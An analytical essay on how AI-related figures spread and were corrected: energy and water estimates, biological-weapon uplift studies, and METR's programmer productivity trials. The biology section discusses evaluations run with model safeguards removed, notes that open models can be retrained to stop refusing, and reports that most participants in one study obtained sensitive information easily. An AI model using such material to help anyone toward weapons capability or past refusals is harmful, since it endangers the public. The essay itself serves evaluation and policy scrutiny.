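The same sample is more damning for "five cars", which nine of the 100 articles repeated. All nine appeared at least a year and a half after Google's data, because they were about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Specialists did little better. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, explain carefully that the figure described an architecture search, but they repeat the 626,155 pounds without mentioning that Patterson and colleagues had found it many times too high.

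Numbers also came to seem more authoritative as they were repeated. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit, used de Vries's figure of 2.9 watt-hours in a 2024 report. Information for Practice, a website hosted by New York University, then credited the figure to the institute, so a reader would naturally assume that electricity experts had measured it.

Figures that favour AI were also widely repeated, including the claim that it could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which gave its experience with clients as the only basis for the figure. A later report that Google commissioned from the same firm repeated the range, again without showing how savings on individual projects add up to a share of global emissions.

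### A thousand times a town's water

Karen Hao, who wrote MIT Technology Review's article on the five cars, made a thousandfold unit error in *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, could use over a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Google's filing gave 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The local water agency had put the residents' use in 2019 at about 5.1 million litres, which gives a ratio of 1,045. In the correct units, the residents used about 5.1 billion litres, and the ratio is 1.045.

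In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) describes an error he noticed in November by dividing the reported water use by the number of residents. At 5.1 million litres a year, each resident would have had less than 0.2 litres a day, about a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington and claims no expertise in water, was apparently the first to point this out publicly, six months after the book was published.

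Hao replied within days in the comments under Masley's post. The number had looked strange to Hao too, and a Chilean colleague had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres, but the agency never answered. Hao kept the number because Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute vouched for it. After Masley's post, Hao had the colleague ask the agency again, and on 17 December published a new sentence for the book, saying that the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

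Hao corrected a second passage at the same time, changing "consume" to "use" in the claim that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The book had cited researchers at the University of California, Riverside, for this figure, but it was their estimate of withdrawals, meaning all the water taken from a source. Power stations return most of what they withdraw. In the next sentence of the study, the researchers estimated consumption, the part that evaporates, at about a tenth as much.

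Masley had called the Cerrillos figure 4,500 times too high, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw and a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its allowance. Hao declined to apply a discount, arguing that nobody knows the right one for an unbuilt data centre and that operators sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Those reasons make Hao's wording, "could use", defensible, though readers would learn more from seeing both the maximum and the discounted figure. Masley's calculation also has a small error, giving a million gallons a day as 1.77 billion litres a year when it is about 1.4 billion, but the resulting share of the wider water system stays near 3 per cent.

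The corrected ratio is still large. WIRED (2025) remarked that a request for one building to use more water than all of a district's residents is "nothing to sneeze at", especially in a drought that had lasted almost 15 years. Google had halted the project in 2024, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. The correction has itself been described too broadly. The Carnegie Endowment advertised a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) as explaining why a bestselling book overestimated "AI's water use" by a factor of a thousand, although the error concerned one planned building.

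### Secrecy and total use

Luccioni and colleagues blame the bad numbers largely on AI companies. They examined 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models, and then fell. In May 2025, 84 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, was handled by models whose developers had disclosed nothing useful about their environmental impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that reveal none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

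The argument fits the 3 watt-hour estimate very well. OpenAI could have replaced it with a measurement at any time after 2023, and Epoch AI asked for one. The argument fits "five cars" only partly, since Google had published most of what Strubell and colleagues needed, but in a confusing form. In Cerrillos, Google's figure was public, and the error was in a government document. Elsewhere, water use has also been kept secret. According to WIRED, a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used.

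A low figure per query, even an accurate one, is also a poor guide to AI's total energy use. In early 2025 ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day, which at 0.3 watt-hours each would need only 12.5 megawatts. By mid-2026, Ostrovsky reports, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide. Ten billion messages a day at 0.6 watt-hours each would need 250 megawatts, little more than 1 per cent of even 20 gigawatts. Most of the power must therefore go to other uses, such as training, experiments and AI agents, which read and write far more text than a chatbot does. The figure per query is enough for someone deciding whether to feel guilty about asking ChatGPT a question, but not for planning a grid.

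National totals also don't show local effects. AI uses only a few per cent of American electricity, but nitrogen dioxide levels rose in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed gas turbines for a nearby data centre. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that AI's water use was not a nationwide crisis but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

Estimates of total electricity use can also be inflated. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity, and predicted that the digital economy would take half of the grid's output within a decade. By December, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had checked the inputs and found that the 8 per cent figure was about eight times too high. A fuller study from the laboratory estimated that all office, telephone and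 network equipment together used around 3 per cent. Politicians and investment analysts continued to quote the 8 per cent figure.

The predicted surge did not come for a long time. Patterson and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Koomey, that found the energy use of the world's data centres had grown by only 6 per cent since 2010 while their computing capacity grew by 550 per cent. Part of the saving came from moving work out of wasteful server rooms into large cloud data centres, which companies can do only once. At the Iowa site where Google trained the Evolved Transformer, cooling and other overheads already added just 11 per cent to the computers' electricity use. The power needs of AI data centres have recently doubled about every year, so the failure of the 1999 forecast is a reason to check the inputs of today's forecasts but a poor reason to dismiss them.

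### The four dates

The "five cars" figure was corrected after about 22 months and the water comparison after six months. The 3 watt-hours figure was corrected after roughly a year, if one takes 2024 as the year it became widespread.

| Figure | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five cars" | June 2019 | Mid-2019 | April 2021 | Poor: nine of 100 articles on ChatGPT's energy use still repeated it |
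| 3 watt-hours per query | October 2023 | By 2024 | February 2025; company figures in June and August 2025 | Unclear: the only count of articles ends in April 2025 |
| "A thousand times" the residents' water | May 2025 | The following months | November 2025; new wording on 17 December | Hao, within about a month; copies already sold keep the error |

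## How much AI helps a novice towards a biological weapon

Researchers cannot directly measure how much AI helps a novice build a biological weapon, because they may not let volunteers try to build one. They instead give people harmless tasks, such as answering biology questions, writing plans for experts to grade or doing safe laboratory exercises. They use the results to estimate uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Estimating uplift therefore requires a comparison group that works without AI, which was missing from the exercise that made the claim of AI uplift well known.

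### The classroom exercise and the Senate forecast

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested possible viruses and general ways to obtain them. The researchers based their paper on what each group reported finding.

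Soice and colleagues concluded in their abstract that once scientists had credibly identified dangerous viruses, language models would make them "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. Later in the paper, they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably causing a pandemic, and called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise". They did not test whether the students could carry out any of the steps, and they had no comparison group working without chatbots.

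On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying how much AI could help a novice towards a biological weapon (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). They had found that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". In the forecast that people remember, Amodei extrapolated to the systems of two to three years later and saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply every step still missing, unless suitable guardrails prevented it.

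The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* summarised this as a fear that AI could be used to make such weapons "in as little as two years". The summary omitted the three-year end of the range and the condition about guardrails. Because companies did add guardrails, an absence of attacks by July 2026, the end of the forecast period, would not refute the forecast.

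### The missing comparison group

Policy papers soon cited the MIT exercise as evidence that chatbots make biological weapons easier to build. In early November 2023, the blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* after following every citation about biological risk in a GovAI paper on openly releasing powerful models. 1a3orn wanted evidence that chatbots provide information people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information is what stops people from building a weapon. Better explanations would help little if the obstacle were equipment or skill.

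The citations led to statements from Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not inspect, and to the MIT exercise. 1a3orn objected that the exercise had no group that used only ordinary search, and reported finding most of the alarming material with a few Google searches. A second experiment, apparently by the same team, had people question an openly released model and also lacked an internet-only group.

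1a3orn's critique was right about the evidence but unfair to GovAI, whose paper it described as an argument for banning powerful open models. Commenters replied by quoting a footnote in which GovAI's researchers declined to claim that existing models were too risky. An experiment without a comparison group also cannot show that uplift is zero. freedomandutility (2023) shared the critique on 2 November in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, and concluded more narrowly that policy papers were overconfident and the field needed better experiments.

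### RAND and OpenAI

The American think tank RAND had by then designed a study with an internet-only group, using models from summer 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams of three play attackers and write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two unnamed chatbots. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight specialists scored each plan's biology and practicality separately, from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan with strong biology that nobody could carry out scored badly. For example, a plan with a 9 and a 1 got 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

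Teams with chatbots did not score significantly differently from teams without them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 64 times in 100. But with only four teams in the comparison group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one team of experienced chatbot users scored almost double the corresponding teams, so who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

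Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning an attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested, and that they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh quotes them as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and suggests that this overstates a result about written plans.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared the same month. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. They worked alone, with or without GPT-4, to find the information needed for one specified scenario. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

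Critics disputed how OpenAI had tested for statistical significance. OpenAI had applied a correction for testing several outcomes, and Walsh reports that the results would have been significant without it. Researchers make such corrections because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests ten outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10), if the tests are independent. One standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to reach 0.5 per cent.

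Scientists normally use this statistical correction to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist. But it also makes them more likely to miss a real effect, which is the more serious mistake for a warning system like the one OpenAI was building. The scoring may also have hidden some uplift, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, and so scored much like someone who had found nothing.

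Two years later, Gupta and colleagues wrongly listed OpenAI's experiment among evaluations that relied on qualitative judgments "without control groups". The experiment had a control group, and the 2024 argument was about how to compare the two groups.

### Planning with newer models

Anthropic published its own figures in May 2025, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The ratio of about 2.5 became the headline number.

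The maximum possible ratio depends on the comparison group's score, so ratios from different tests cannot be compared directly. If that group scores 25 per cent, even perfect plans would give an uplift ratio of only 4. The sample was also very small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for using as few as 8 to 10 participants.

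A much larger planning study, from Amazon, had a more reassuring result for biology. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little relevant education, 139 of them for the biological scenario. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan alone and revised it with the model's help a day later. Specialists who did not know which plans had involved AI found no material uplift in biology, although they did find it for radiological weapons. They also judged the model's instructions expert-level in 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biological plans. A chatbot can therefore produce expert material, as it did in the MIT classroom, without improving its users' plans much more than an internet search would.

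A gain counted as "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and at least a tenth of the scoring range.

### Two results from February 2026

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested laboratory work rather than written plans. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory were given a harmless three-day exercise. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least that favourable to it about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

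*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used safe materials but required skills that someone making a virus would also need. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group got written instructions or human help.

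Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it or raising it more than two and a half times.

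Most of the other results favour AI. People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. On the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the typical gain at 1.42 times, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Still, the best reading of the whole trial is that AI helped modestly.

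The same month, Zhang and colleagues reported large gains on tasks done at a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of hard biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored specialists without it on three of the four sets that had specialists' scores, but the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

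It is unclear what the 4.16 measures. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues write that performance rose about fourfold "in the most extreme case", and an overall gain cannot normally exceed the most extreme one. The figure may be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If so, a novice who got 20 per cent of answers right without AI, for example, would get 51 per cent right with it, about 2.5 times as many. That would still be a large gain, but "four times more accurate" would overstate it.

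### Why both can be true

The laboratory interval ends at 2.62 and the computer-task interval starts at 2.63, but the two studies would contradict each other only if they measured the same thing. Both used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference in results.

The type of task explains much of the difference. Language models are good at the kind of written question that Zhang and colleagues asked. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that a novice could do well by accepting the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice also has to choose the right materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave participants wrong recommendations on one difficult task, and people new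 to a field have trouble catching such mistakes. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

This fits 1a3orn's second point. Both groups had to work out for themselves how to do each task, so there was plenty of room for better information to help. It did help people start sooner and get further, but after eight weeks most of them were apparently held back by something other than a lack of information.

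An average over novices may be the wrong thing to measure, since an attack needs only one capable person. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* treats the risk as depending on whom the tools help most. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a later RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide "motivated users" to such weapons. Their examples can show what a model can provide, but not how much it adds, because there is no comparison group. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people whom AI helped much more than others and found none, but they could check this on only one task because too few people completed the harder ones.

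### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its power to detect an effect. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

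A rough calculation shows what this means for policy. Holding the internet-only rate at 6.6 per cent, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to

6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%

or nearly 11 percentage points more people succeeding. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts test results into estimates of attack risk, works through a case in which AI increases the number of science graduates able to make a complex virus by 10 percentage points. The trial's main result does not quite exclude a gain of that size, although it tested less qualified people on simplified tasks. It does make a gain like that unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

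The trial is also a partial test of Amodei's forecast, since it took place almost exactly two years after his testimony, with the safety filters off. Novices with AI still mostly failed, which counts against the early end of the forecast. The trial cannot show whether the three-year end was right, because its newest model dates from August 2025. Newer models have since made the result a poor guide to what novices can do with AI now, as also happened with METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. One change since the trial is that AI agents may increasingly plan experiments and operate specialised biological software and automated laboratories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum is an industry body that helped pay for the trial. If machines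 take over some of the manual work, novices' lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less.

### Expert estimates of epidemic risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if they assumed that an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 per cent if they also assumed that governments required checks on orders of synthetic DNA and AI companies protected their models.

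The fivefold rise in the likelihood of a pandemic was conditional, so "AI makes pandemics five times likelier" misstates it. Most of the experts expected the condition to be met only after 2030, but the test's developers found that o3 had already met it by April 2025. This suggests that the higher figure should apply now. However, the experts were imagining a world some years away, and may have assumed that other things would have changed by then as well. Also, o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where excellent results on written tests did little to help novices.

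Specialists and skilled forecasters also overestimated uplift in the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, they expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the AI group's completion rate was not double that of the internet-only group. One small trial cannot discredit the 1.5 per cent figure, but it is a reason to treat that figure as a summary of expert opinion rather than a measured risk.

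### Companies' thresholds and safeguards

AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological weapons. The planning trial was one reason Anthropic applied that level to Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

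OpenAI's 2025 framework also measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. This is sensible because "the internet" now includes AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their comparison group from using AI. A company that compared each new model with whatever was already online could find little uplift every time, even as the total uplift from AI grew.

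Amazon's rule reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 approach, under which a small study could not provide the reassurance needed to avoid the stricter level. Gupta and colleagues count uplift only if they find positive evidence of it, so a model tends to pass when the study is small or noisy. Amazon's study reduces this problem by using 527 participants. When it found radiological uplift, the company added safety training and content filters, then retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

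Both the laboratory trial and Anthropic's planning trial removed the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so neither measures how much help an ordinary customer would get. Safeguards are imperfect, however. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The approach in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* combines safeguards with special access for vetted defenders, who need some of the knowledge that safeguards restrict.

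Models that anyone can download are harder to protect, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the biological weapons risk of one such model. It reports that the model refused or deflected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests across all categories of harm. That figure describes the model as released, and may not hold for a modified copy.

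### The numbers still in use and their four dates

People who think the danger is exaggerated can quote RAND's "no significant difference" or the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent from the laboratory. Those who are worried can quote Anthropic's 2.5, the 4.16 from the computer tasks or the experts' 1.5 per cent. All of these come from real studies, and nearly all the disagreement is about what they apply to. Some researchers now mention the limits of the studies they cite. Gupta and colleagues, for example, give the date of the models RAND tested when they repeat its result, and note that the MIT exercise had no control group. Zhang and colleagues still cite the MIT exercise as one of the sources of concern about uplift, but don't mention the missing control group.

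The MIT exercise was corrected within five months. RAND's and OpenAI's results drew published criticism within about two months, but the newer models that limited their relevance came more than a year later.

| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make pandemic viruses accessible to novices (MIT exercise) | June 2023 | By autumn 2023, in policy papers | Early November 2023 | Good in new studies, which mostly include a comparison group; mixed in citations |
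| AI could fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years | 25 July 2023 | The same week | February 2026, for the two-year end only | Unclear |
| No significant uplift (RAND and OpenAI) | January 2024 | Early 2024 | March 2024 on the limits of the studies; May 2025 with a newer model | Partial: some later papers give the age of the models |
| 5.2 against 6.6 per cent in the laboratory | February 2026 | 2026 | Wide interval and age of the models stated at publication | Too early to tell |
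| 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks | February 2026 | 2026 | None yet; the laboratory trial limits its scope | Too early to tell |

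## The finding that AI slowed programmers by 19 per cent

Sceptics of fast AI progress often cite METR's July 2025 report that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their work when they could use AI. Many forecasts of fast progress assume that AI will speed up programming, including the programming needed to build better AI, so a slowdown looked like evidence against those forecasts. METR also publishes the time-horizon measurements behind some of them, and had no obvious motive to find a slowdown.

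### Sixteen programmers, 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. Each programmer did some jobs with AI allowed and some without, so the study was not comparing two groups that might differ in skill.

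Between February and June 2025 the programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. With AI allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers wanted to know

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

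On raw averages, tasks took 34 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Judging by the programmers' own forecasts, those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Taking 19 per cent longer means working about 16 per cent more slowly (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). Becker and colleagues still call the result a 19 per cent slowdown, which they admit is "a mild abuse of language".

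The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. That belief was 39 percentage points from the measured 19 per cent increase, a gap that METR usually rounds to 40. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the programmers' own, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

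Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results, although the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. Inexperience with the tools does not clearly explain it. Only 44 per cent of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. With 16 people, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence either way.

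### How the limits fell away

Becker and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean AI tools were useless to programmers in general. They said the tools might still help a lot with starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even experienced programmers on large projects. The paper's title includes two limits on the result, "Early-2025" and "Experienced".

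The paper came out on 10 July 2025, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which quoted the abstract and so included the limits on the finding. Shorter retellings left these out. For example, the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that the study was "all over the place" and had found developers who used AI to be 20 per cent slower "than those who didn't". It omits the developers' experience, the large projects they worked on and the date, and describes a comparison between tasks as one between people.

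Some readers knew about the finding's limits and rejected them. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Ruby's post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* accused the researchers of spinning their result as narrowly as possible. The commenter thought AI was more likely to slow programmers down than speed them up, except for the most incompetent ones doing the most routine work. The trial can't support this, because it included neither beginners nor small new projects.

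### The programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
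|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thought programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, partly because participants said so in conversation, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change.

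The main problem was that programmers increasingly refused to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

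Randomisation cannot correct for this, because the coin flip comes after the programmer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose someone has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. Over all ten tasks it saves

(6 × 10% + 4 × 60%) ÷ 10 = 30%

If the programmer holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial can show a saving of only 10 per cent, even if it assigns the rest fairly. The measured saving is also too small if the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up.

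This reasoning assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. If their guesses were worthless, holding tasks back would not bias the result in either direction. Still, a programmer who expects AI to cut a task from twenty hours to two is probably right that it would save time. Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of the speed-up.

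Other flaws make it less certain that the estimate is a lower bound. Some programmers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and if they were less thorough with AI, part of the time saved was not a real gain. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR judged these problems less serious than the selection problem.

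### Measurements from 2026

Researchers then looked for methods that did not require anyone to give up AI. One METR researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The speedups estimated in METR (2026) range from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher treats them as a soft upper limit. Most of the staff used Claude Code for only part of the day. Someone who codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

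People also use AI for things they would never have done by hand. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) explains why time saved on such tasks exaggerates the gain in value. A researcher who gets an attractive data dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has saved a lot of time on something of little value. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates for the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

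Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in their total output at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

However, AI may simply write longer code. In METR's first trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also speeds up trivial code more than important code, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times.

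Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies and found that AI tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) also describes a study in which developers wrote much more code with AI without a matching increase in the software they released.

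The latest design avoids refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two models on one task, so its result cannot be compared with the 19 per cent slowdown, which was measured against working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up a whole company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

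### How far to trust what programmers report

Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were slower with AI but believed it made them faster.

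The gap between perceived and measured speed in that trial gives a rough idea of how large the survey's error could be. The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI (1 ÷ 0.8), but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, the threefold gain in speed would be twofold, and the 1.4-fold gain in value would disappear. The factor comes from 16 people using tools that are now old, so the calculation shows only that an error of this size could remove much of the reported gain. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more, and was confident that the two whose public work it could check were exaggerating. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 gap, reported smaller gains than any other group.

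Changes in self-reported speed-ups may be more reliable than the speed-ups themselves. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in one survey and four times in another seven months later. It extrapolates the part above one, which grew from 0.25 to 3, and argues that bias would matter only if it had grown a lot between the surveys. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by a constant proportion. But if they overestimate their speed by a constant factor of 1.5, the first survey becomes a slight slowdown, which leaves no initial gain for calculating a growth rate. Self-reports are good evidence that programmers value the tools and reasonable evidence that the tools have improved, but poor evidence of how many times faster anyone works.

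### Right about early 2025

The slowdown in the first trial was probably real at the time. Becker and colleagues got a similar result with other statistical methods and found evidence against several ways the experiment itself could have caused it. The exact size was always doubtful because the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Heavy users of AI may also have stayed away from the first trial, as Becker and colleagues noted at the time. But the second trial tested different tools, after coding agents had come into wide use, so a speed-up in late 2025 does not refute a slowdown that spring. Applying the 19 per cent figure to all programmers was always a mistake, and even people who quoted it carefully were later wrong to keep treating it as current.

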